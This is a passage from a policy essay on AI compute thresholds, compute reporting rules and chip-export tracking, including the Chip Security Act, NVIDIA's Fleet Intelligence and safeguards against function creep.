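where T is the threshold in FLOP and p(t) is the price of one FLOP at time t. If the price halves every two years, it halves five times in ten years, and the cost falls 32-fold. Suppose that 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million at the start, the figure in New York's early bill. Ten years later it costs about $3.1 million, which a university or a small company might be able to afford.

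If the cost of computing halves every two years, the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold falls by 86% in less than six years. Inflation took 51 years to reduce the real value of the $10,000 threshold by the same percentage. A chip shortage could slow the fall in computing costs or even temporarily reverse it.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that the number of models above each threshold will grow quickly, reaching 165 above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. It estimates 23 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, when the research group Epoch AI had counted 24. This match is fairly weak evidence that the method is accurate, because the forecasters used the same Epoch database to set the size of that year's largest model.

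Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It expected about 10 notable models above that level by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The range for 2027 is 10 to 80. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so a law that treats each modified version as a separate model could cover more.

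Falling prices explain only part of this growth. In the main forecast, the computation used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, while spending on its hardware triples. Better hardware and longer runs contribute only about a 1.5-fold increase a year, and most of the rest depends on investors continuing to pay. If investors stopped paying, fewer developers would cross the threshold in the next few years than these forecasts suggest, but crossing it would still get cheaper.

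The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are hard to check because AI companies usually keep their training computation secret. Outsiders have to estimate it, and a disclosure by Anthropic this month suggests that their estimates have often been too high.

### More capable models with less computation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many AI tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The computation needed would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

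This calculation probably overstates how easily small developers can catch up. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements raise efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A developer whose run is 36 times smaller may not get the full benefit.

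On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). This matters because California's law also counts those stages.

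"Most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models being above the threshold. Someone replying to backslashN guessed that a recent one had used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So the threshold may still catch the most capable models while missing others that are nearly as capable.

McCandlish similarly warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, 凤凰网 reports. He said that because the rules relied on it, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

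McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. That weakens the suspicion that the company may be asking for regulation to burden them. His argument for a lower threshold is good, but it also supports wider coverage and could justify another reduction as soon as algorithms improve again. In the 2028 forecast, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP roughly doubles the number of models covered, from 81 to 165, though limiting the change to large developers would reduce the effect.

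The Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI, has also led to pressure for new duties. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking new provisions on containing models.

### Should the threshold move?

Indexing a cash threshold is simple because inflation changes its real value in only one direction. A compute threshold would have to rise to keep the cost of crossing it constant, but fall to keep covering models of the same capability. The table assumes that the price of computation halves every two years, that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, and that 10²⁶ FLOP initially costs $100 million.

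| | Start | After 2 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of crossing a fixed threshold | $100 million | $50 million | $18 million |
| Threshold that keeps the cost constant | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Threshold that keeps capability constant | 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Cost of crossing the constant-capability threshold | $100 million | $1.4 million | $2,300 |

The sixfold rate may not last for five years, and small runs may not benefit from it fully. But even if the last figure is too low by a factor of 100, a threshold lowered to keep covering the same capability would eventually cover training runs that thousands of people could afford. Monitoring that began with a few large companies would then extend to ordinary computing.

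New York's early bill would have worked roughly like the second row. It required both 10²⁶ FLOP and a compute cost above $100 million. Once 10²⁶ FLOP cost less than that, a model would have needed more compute to meet the cost test, so the effective threshold would have risen as prices fell. This would have protected small developers but exempted increasingly capable models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would also review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The official would have to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and consider improvements in algorithms, even though such improvements would usually call for lower thresholds. The bill would also bar states from imposing similar new duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so a state could not fill the gap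 with a lower threshold. The ban on lowering thresholds is a strong safeguard against function creep, since wider coverage would need a new act of Congress. But it may be too strict if 10²⁶ already misses models that Congress wants to cover.

The EU's law is more flexible because the European Commission can change the threshold, but the law has no formula for adjusting it automatically. Some researchers have recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Anthropic, which had better information about its own models, later said that 10²⁶ was too high.

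### Capability tests

Regulators could test what a model can do instead of counting operations. Tests come closer to measuring what regulators care about, but someone first has to decide which models to test, and it may be most useful to know about a dangerous model before its training ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using computation as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and updating the threshold and adding other measures over time. One such measure is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). It would need regular estimates of algorithmic progress, and the companies hold much of the evidence for those.

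Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set voluntary limits based partly on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, welcomes the data but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

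Tests that rely on judgement depend less on getting one number right. In a 2020 audit, GAO reported that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. But judgement also gives the people applying the test more freedom to widen it. Both points apply to the EU's power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Developer size and expiry

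Exempting small developers could limit the damage from a lower compute threshold. If the threshold fell to 10²⁵ but applied only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI, universities and small firms would remain exempt even as computing got cheaper. A small company with a dangerous model, perhaps one distilled from a competitor's, would also be exempt. This seems acceptable for now, because most models near the frontier come from companies with very large budgets.

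The effect of a size test depends on how the law combines it with the compute test. In California's law and the FRONTIER Act, size adds duties only for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. A company could spend $10 billion on AI and still not be covered if none of its models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Dollar thresholds also need adjusting for inflation, which the FRONTIER Act lets the official take into account.

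An expiry date would force legislators to choose a number again. A duty to review a threshold is weaker because the old number stays in force if the review is late, as happened when the Treasury missed its deadline on cash reports. California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature can ignore the advice. Algorithms are improving sixfold a year, so even two years is a long time to wait. The risk of an expiry date is that a compute threshold might come up for renewal just after a serious AI incident, when legislators would be tempted to set it much lower than the evidence justified.

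## Could compute reporting and chip tracking be turned to other uses?

A compute threshold determines which developers must report, but limits on how officials use the reports have to come from other parts of the law. Current reporting rules put few limits on reuse, though they collect little that a police force or tax agency would want. Chip tracking has moved faster. Congress is close to requiring it for exported AI chips, and the largest maker of those chips is starting to require it of some customers. Monitoring has also begun to spread from the chips to the companies that rent them. Other expansions, such as tracking chips inside the United States, are still conjecture.

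### What developers disclose

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI created the broadest American reporting duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the military during the Korean War, so AI reporting itself began as a new use of a wartime law. President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring quarterly reports.

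| Rule | What developers disclose | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US order, 2023 to January 2025 | Large training runs and their security, who holds the finished model, safety test results, and the location and size of large computing clusters | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold and, on request, the computation, time and energy used in training | European Commission |
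| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, summaries of the risks from using models internally, and serious incidents | The public (plans) and the state's emergency office (the rest) |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plans, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The public (plans) and an office in the state's financial regulator (incidents) |

These rules protect companies' secrets better than they limit how governments use the information companies report. The Defense Production Act makes it a crime to disclose information that a company gave in confidence, unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government. It must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security, but the law doesn't restrict what the recipients use the reports for.

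The EU's rule is stricter. Authorities may request only the data they need to apply the AI Act, and they must keep it confidential. But the same article leaves in place any duty to provide information under national criminal law. Singapore's minister overlooked a similar duty when he promised that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing.

For now, this matters less than it did in Singapore, because the reports contain little about individuals. California and New York don't require developers to report each training run. Cloud reporting would reveal more. In January 2024, Biden's Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers collect foreign customers' names, addresses and payment details, but the department never adopted it.

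### How to track a chip

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require tracking of advanced AI chips sold abroad. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text to the House of Representatives in June. Within a year of the law passing, each exported chip would need a "security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under an American arms embargo, or to any other country that the Commerce Secretary names. The text lists three main methods:

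- Inspection: someone periodically checks or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- Attestation: an American company, or another that the Secretary trusts, periodically certifies that it can account for all its chips.
- Ping-based location: a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply.

The last method depends on the speed of light. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that proves its identity, and the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance:

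d ≤ v × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away, so it can't be in China. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed one up without stealing the chip's key.

A ping reveals little beyond a chip's approximate location, and nothing about what the chip is computing. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify a country, but often not a building.

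It would also be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 servers. The servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year, far less than the price of the chips in one large data centre.

### The bill became narrower

The original bill, as recorded in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), covered more than chip location. It ordered a study of other mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" (ways to check what a chip is doing) and ways to change how smuggled chips work. The study could also consider mechanisms that served any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate. If the Secretary found a mechanism suitable, the department had to require it.

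The June 2026 text dropped all of this. It still orders studies of possible improvements, but mainly to detect smuggling and enforce export law, and the Secretary can decide whether to require any of them. It also requires confidentiality and cybersecurity to be prioritised, which is a small but useful constraint on the design.

The narrower text still leaves a lot to the Secretary's discretion. The studies must cover "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which could bring back workload verification. The Secretary could then require it without a vote in Congress. The text also lets the department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and it doesn't specify which other agencies may see that record.

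Some of the protections are weaker than they look. The text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require kill switches, require changes to hardware or apply the rules to chips in the United States, but it doesn't forbid any of these. A future Secretary would still need legal authority for each, but could look for it elsewhere in export law, which the text expressly leaves intact.

The Act is now likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, which is also how the American register of company owners became law in 2021. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so the Act's wording may differ from the June version.

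### NVIDIA's monitoring software

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced monitoring software in December 2025 without waiting for the law. It described the software, later called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service for monitoring performance, temperature and power use so that data centres could keep more of their chips running. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* notes that customers would install the software themselves, and that NVIDIA said it contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. But the company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in.

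The software soon became less optional. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far.

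In about a year, a maintenance tool gained a new purpose, export enforcement, and the Commerce Department became an outside user of its records. Some customers also lost the right to refuse the tool. Because NVIDIA announced the change openly, it doesn't count as function creep under the stricter test. A company that installed the software to find overheating chips might still feel that the terms had changed.

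NVIDIA's customers have little bargaining power because its chips are scarce. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that neoclouds must also tell NVIDIA who their own customers are and how much capacity each needs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a reported demand that foreign cloud providers get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China. NVIDIA also has commercial reasons to want this information, since it has to decide who gets its chips.

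### Supporters and critics

Supporters of chip tracking want to stop smuggling. In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth had reached China in three months. This month Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

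The support crosses party lines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". American Compass and two other conservative groups have urged House leaders to keep stronger chip export controls in the defence bill. Some people outside Congress think the Act doesn't go far enough. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that periodic inspections give owners time to move chips, and prefers random ones.

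The semiconductor industry has objected to the tracking requirements on grounds of cost and feasibility. Its American trade association, which includes NVIDIA, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA staff privately told him they could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). NVIDIA has since promised to deploy its own version of chip tracking, which makes the feasibility objection hard to sustain. The industry also worries, with better reason, that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

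China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over possible backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers could exploit them. That argument is stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks, since a chip's location can be checked by timing a ping, which requires neither. In July 2026 Beijing also denounced the plan to add chip controls to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing has an obvious interest in weak export controls, but any government might reasonably worry about what a later firmware update could add.

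Researchers who favour governing AI through computing power have acknowledged some of the risk. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that poorly designed forms of this governance could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

### Export control is not AI safety

Both the Act and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* treat location checks as a way to enforce export controls, which is a different purpose from preventing dangerous AI. A developer could train a dangerous model on chips that are where they are permitted to be, and the tracking system would report nothing wrong.

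The same system could still help with safety. For example, a regulator could compare the chip record with developers' reports to look for large clusters that nobody had declared. But this would give the system a new purpose and probably a new user. People who hope that export tracking will eventually support AI safety rules are therefore relying on the system's uses to expand. They could avoid function creep in the stricter sense by openly asking Congress to approve the new purpose.

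### Which expansions are plausible?

The table compares possible expansions with what has happened so far and with the closest older case.

| Expansion | Dimension | Evidence so far | Older precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From chips to cloud customers | Wider coverage | Already happening | CALEA's extension to internet providers |
| From voluntary to compulsory | Weaker safeguards | Already happening at NVIDIA | TraceTogether |
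| From location to workload | Deeper collection | In the 2025 bill, then dropped | Nuclear safeguards after 1991 |
| From exported to domestic chips | Wider coverage | Conjecture | Swedish preventive surveillance |
| From export control to AI safety | New purposes | Conjecture | Israeli phone tracking |
| To trade or political pressure | New purposes | Related powers only | Anti-money-laundering rules in Serbia |
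| To tax or ordinary crime | New purposes and new users | Conjecture | TraceTogether and US tax returns |

The expansion to cloud customers follows from a gap in export controls: Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, for example in Malaysia, instead of smuggling them. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule began to require a licence for overseas data centres that supply more than 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 760 NVIDIA H100 chips by the department's usual measure, to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already over the limit have until February 2027 to comply. To follow the rule, operators have to know who their customers are, where they are based and how much computing each one uses.

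The rule also gives officials a reason to want workload data. A ping can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not who is using it. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already records how busy each chip is and how heavily it uses its memory, according to the company's technical description. These readings are mainly for finding faults, and they don't identify a user or a model. But a government that wanted to know more about how companies use their chips could start by asking for them.

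Tracking chips inside the United States would be a bigger legal step, because the Act's requirements apply only when a chip goes abroad or changes hands abroad. It would require little technical change, since American data centres use the same chips. It could also be justified as export control, because smugglers can buy chips in America and ship them out. Sweden's surveillance powers first covered foreigners and later citizens, and the FBI began searching messages collected from foreign targets for information about Americans. These cases don't show that chip tracking will take the same course, but a promise to monitor only foreigners gives Americans little protection.

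Officials could also use tracking in trade disputes. The June text lets the Secretary set different requirements for different regions and companies, partly based on foreign policy objectives. The Secretary might require only occasional inspections in a friendly country but constant pings in a less friendly one. The Trump administration already used export controls for bargaining in 2025, when it agreed to let NVIDIA sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

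In February 2026, according to press reports, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting order, to force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. The threat didn't involve data from compute reporting, but a government in a dispute with a developer would probably find it useful to know the size and location of the developer's computing clusters.

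Tax collection and ordinary policing seem the least likely uses of chip data. Tax inspectors might be interested in a record of expensive equipment and its users, but companies' accounts already show most of what they need. Police would find cloud customer records more tempting, especially if they included names and payment details.

### Is AI monitoring like the older systems?

There are good reasons to expect less function creep here than in the older cases. Unlike bank reporting, reporting of the largest training runs affects only a few companies, which have lawyers and lobbyists and know when they have to report. Most people don't own a data-centre chip, and the June text excludes chips made for other uses. A chip's location is also much less personal than a phone call or a bank statement.

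Political influence may protect chip owners less than it protected American gun owners, though. NVIDIA helped defeat an earlier chip bill in 2025, after what Senator Jim Banks describes as a $5 million lobbying campaign. A year later it was imposing tracking on its customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls this a shift from the company's past opposition. NVIDIA needs the government's permission to sell many of its chips abroad, so it has a reason to trade some of its customers' privacy for access to markets. Most of those customers are foreign and don't vote in American elections.

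Some features of AI computing make expansion more likely than in the older cases. A truck toll records trucks, but the same AI chips can run weather forecasts, drug research, military planning and private conversations with a chatbot. Detailed monitoring of the chips' work could therefore reveal information about all of these activities. Governments also care much more about AI than they did about truck routes. And American officials see competition with China as a long-term problem, so they are unlikely to decide that the emergency is over and the monitoring can stop.

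The best comparison among older systems depends on the design. A system that only checks which country a chip is in would resemble the German truck toll, with little personal data and a clear purpose, but without the toll's ban on other uses. A system that requires cloud companies to identify and report on their customers would be more like American bank reporting, which also relies on private companies to collect the information and leaves many of the rules to the executive.

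## Which safeguards could keep AI monitoring narrow?

A chip-tracking law could ban other uses of the data it collects, as German law does for toll data. Engineers can also build monitoring systems that collect very little, which leaves less data for a ban to protect. One such safeguard, checking a chip's location by signal delay, is nearly ready. The more ambitious ones exist only in part or as proposals, so AI monitoring will have to rely mostly on legal limits for the next few years.

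*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The table gives the ratings for the main technical safeguards.

| Safeguard | Rating | What exists | Closest older barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term | A rudimentary prototype, and a product in development at NVIDIA | Bluetooth contact tracing, which recorded nearness but not location |
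| Signed totals of computation | Requires research | Some parts, such as counters and secure keys | Apple and Google's matching on the phone |
| Licences that several states must sign | Speculative | Designs only | Europe's ability to refuse bank data |

### Location checks by signal delay

A ping's round-trip time limits how far a chip can be from a trusted server. If a chip in Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, for example, it must be within 300 km.

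Enforcing an export rule doesn't require that much information. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so it would be enough to prove that the chip is within 1,000 km, which any reply within 10 milliseconds does. The chip could therefore wait almost 7 milliseconds before replying, and the people running the server would learn only that it was within 1,000 km. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) suggest such a delay in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They also describe a chip that measures its own distance and reports only whether it is in a permitted area.

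GPS would be a poor substitute. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that fake signals can fool it and that real ones often can't get through a data centre's walls.

Signal delay has worked fairly well in a small test. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used it to check a cloud computer against its true location and 11 false ones. The timings fitted the true location and ruled out 9 of the false ones. One of the 169 test points gave a physically impossible reading, apparently because its own registered location was wrong.

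Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe several ways a determined smuggler could cheat in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Private fibre lines can carry replies faster than ordinary internet traffic, which matters if the system assumes typical speeds rather than the physical maximum. Hackers could also take over a server. The check doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, add that someone with physical access might extract a chip's secret key. Instead of relying on that key, they propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware, which worked in small tests.

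Some of the remedies would make the monitoring less narrow. Avellar and Grunewald mention a central register of where each chip should be, and dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of smuggling. These servers would allow much more precise tracking without changing the chips, unless the chips added their own delay. Location checks could also lead to enforcement. IAPS, a research institute that supports such checks, says in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that regulators might one day remotely lock chips in restricted places.

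### Proving a total without showing the work

A similar idea could work for compute reporting. A developer would prove how much computation a training run used without revealing the model or its data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the basic steps:

1. A meter on the chip counts its activity.
2. A secure part of the chip signs the count with a private key.
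3. The regulator checks the signature with a matching public key, which would expose any later change to the count.

Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor. These processors could add up their FLOP counts and release only a conclusion. If three groups of chips contributed 2 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model, the regulator would learn only that the total was below 10²⁶. A developer could also prove that it had not trained a larger model by accounting for everything its data centres had done.

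As with Apple and Google's contact tracing, the authorities would never hold the detailed records. But the technology is years away. NVIDIA's H100 chip already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

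Even a perfect meter couldn't detect bad intentions, because its readings during a search for security flaws would be the same whether the user planned to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Licences that several states must sign

An operating licence is a digital file that lets a chip do a set amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new one. O'Gara and colleagues explain that each licence would name one chip and carry a serial number, so the owner couldn't copy or reuse the licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on its chips.

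A single government that issued these licences could shut down anyone's chips by refusing to renew them. Requiring signatures from several states would spread this power, but the effect depends on how many must sign. If k of n states must sign, then n − k + 1 states can block a licence by refusing. With five states:

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed to block |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
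| 5 | 1 |

Requiring a signature from only one of five governments to license a chip protects its owner best, because all five would have to agree to shut the chip down. If all five had to sign, any one of them could block everyone's computing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring only one signature to protect against abuse of licences. For changes to the rules built into the chips, they suggest requiring unanimous agreement among a small group of major states. A majority could extend the existing rules, so that one state couldn't stop every chip by refusing to sign an update.

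A unanimity rule would work like the IAEA's system, in which each country must consent to wider inspections. It would also be slow. If researchers discovered that a common training method was dangerous, the state least worried about it could block a ban indefinitely. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a state fails to respond.

Strong enforcement also faces the strongest political objections. A remote off-switch would give the few countries that dominate chip production, above all the United States, power over everyone who buys their chips. By comparison, the IAEA can inspect a country's reactors but can't switch them off. China's health codes showed how easily officials can misuse a system that enforces restrictions automatically.

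### Does verification add to a state's power?

Aarne and Petrie argue that verification without enforcement would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power, because it gives them no new way to restrict anyone, and a chip's owner always knows what the chip is proving and can refuse an illegal demand. Aarne and Petrie add that states intent on surveillance already find it relatively easy.

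This is right about direct control, but most of the misuse in the older cases involved information. Singapore's police and American immigration officers needed only the data. An owner's right to refuse also gives little protection once a law makes refusal a crime. Aarne and Petrie concede that their system would make some reporting requirements easier to introduce, and older monitoring systems often attracted new users because they were easy to reuse.

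Another problem is that an update to the firmware, the basic software built into a device, could make a processor that only verifies today enforce rules. The original plan for these chips included permanent limits on future updates, but Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least at first. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise either one. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change, and it would have to be almost perfect from the start.

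Petrie and colleagues think the best way to protect privacy is probably to use the chips only for verification and never force an update. Owners could then reject updates that reported more about them, but they could also reject fixes for security flaws, which would give regulators less reason to trust the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough.

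Aarne and Petrie's claim therefore holds only while owners can refuse both the demand for proof and the update. Both freedoms depend on laws that a legislature can repeal.

### Legal limits

Aarne and Petrie suggest adding protections against abuse to national laws or even constitutions. The older cases give some idea of how to write them:

- Bans on other uses: A ban should explicitly override other laws, as the German toll law does. It should also be a real ban. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches isn't one, although an advocacy group's explainer, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, says the Act "explicitly forbids" them.
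- Deletion dates: Once the FBI has destroyed a record of a gun sale, a new law can't bring it back. The cost is that investigators lose evidence of violations that take a long time to discover.
- Sunset clauses: These should end the collection as well as the law. Section 702 lapsed in June, but existing orders can keep it running until March.
- Separate custody: After 2015 American phone companies kept the call records, and the NSA had to ask for them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that independent auditors check exported chips, though no system for accrediting them exists yet. Their auditors would upload the evidence to a government database, which would save officials work but wouldn't keep the data out of their hands.
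- Published usage counts: These should cover every way of looking at the data. The FBI left its "participants filter" out of its counts for ten years.
- Penalties: These deter obvious breaches better than generous readings of an exception, which is how American immigration officers got addresses from tax records.

### What narrow monitoring would miss

A developer could avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run among several cloud companies, much as bank customers split up cash deposits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory have been disguised as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each. Catching this would probably require cloud companies to share information about their customers, which would make the system more like bank reporting.

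More intrusive monitoring can fail too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men showed inspectors fake servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Avellar and Grunewald describe another check that would reveal little about an owner's work. Officials would pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. A smuggler who had already moved the chips to China would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on honest owners would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. But the check needs a register of who owns which chips, and officials could use that register for other purposes.

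### A worked design

Suppose a legislature wants a safety regulator to know about large training runs early enough to decide which models to test. The rule below is hypothetical, but most of its limits address problems in older monitoring systems.

- Who reports: Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years report each training run above 10²⁵ FLOP before it starts.
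- Fields: The report gives the developer's name, the country of the data centre, the month training starts, the planned computation (above or below 10²⁶ FLOP) and the safety tests planned. It contains nothing about customers, training data or individual chips.
- Permitted users: Up to 20 named officials at the regulator can read the reports. No other agency may receive, seize or use them under any law, except to prosecute a developer for a false report.
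- Retention: The regulator deletes each report after two years, and an outside auditor confirms it.
- Expiry: The rule ends after four years. Collection stops that day, and the regulator deletes the remaining reports within 90 days.
- Counts and penalties: The system logs every time someone views a report. The auditor publishes the total each year, along with any requests from other agencies. An official who shares a report unlawfully can go to prison.

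The forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 suggests the database would hold a few hundred reports at most, so the auditor could check all of them. The ban would do little to hinder the police, because a detective with a warrant could still get the same facts from the developer.

The next table shows what it would take for the rule to expand.

| Dimension | Change that needs a vote | Change that doesn't |
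| --- | --- | --- |
| New purposes | Repealing the ban on other uses | Reading "safety" more broadly |
| New users | Letting another agency see the reports | Moving the regulator into another agency |
| Wider coverage | Lowering either threshold | More developers reaching $1 billion in spending |
| Deeper collection | Adding a field | Asking developers for extra details "voluntarily" |
| Weaker safeguards | Extending retention or ending audits | Leaving the auditor's post empty |

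The changes in the last column are more worrying because they could happen without much public attention. The legislature could block some of them in advance by defining "safety" as deciding which models to test, forbidding the regulator from requesting anything outside the listed fields, and making the rule lapse if it ever covers more than 30 developers.

It could also suspend reporting whenever a year passes without an audit. A government that wanted the reports would then have a reason to keep the auditor. The American government had no such reason to keep its privacy board when it removed most of the members. But a government that disliked AI regulation could end the reporting just by not appointing an auditor.

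The rule would miss a small company with a dangerous model, and a large one that lied about its computation. Until chips can produce trustworthy signed totals, the regulator would have to rely on companies' own figures and the threat of prosecution. After a serious incident, legislators might well find these gaps unacceptable and remove every limit on monitoring in a single vote. Even then, officials could reuse at most two years of old reports.
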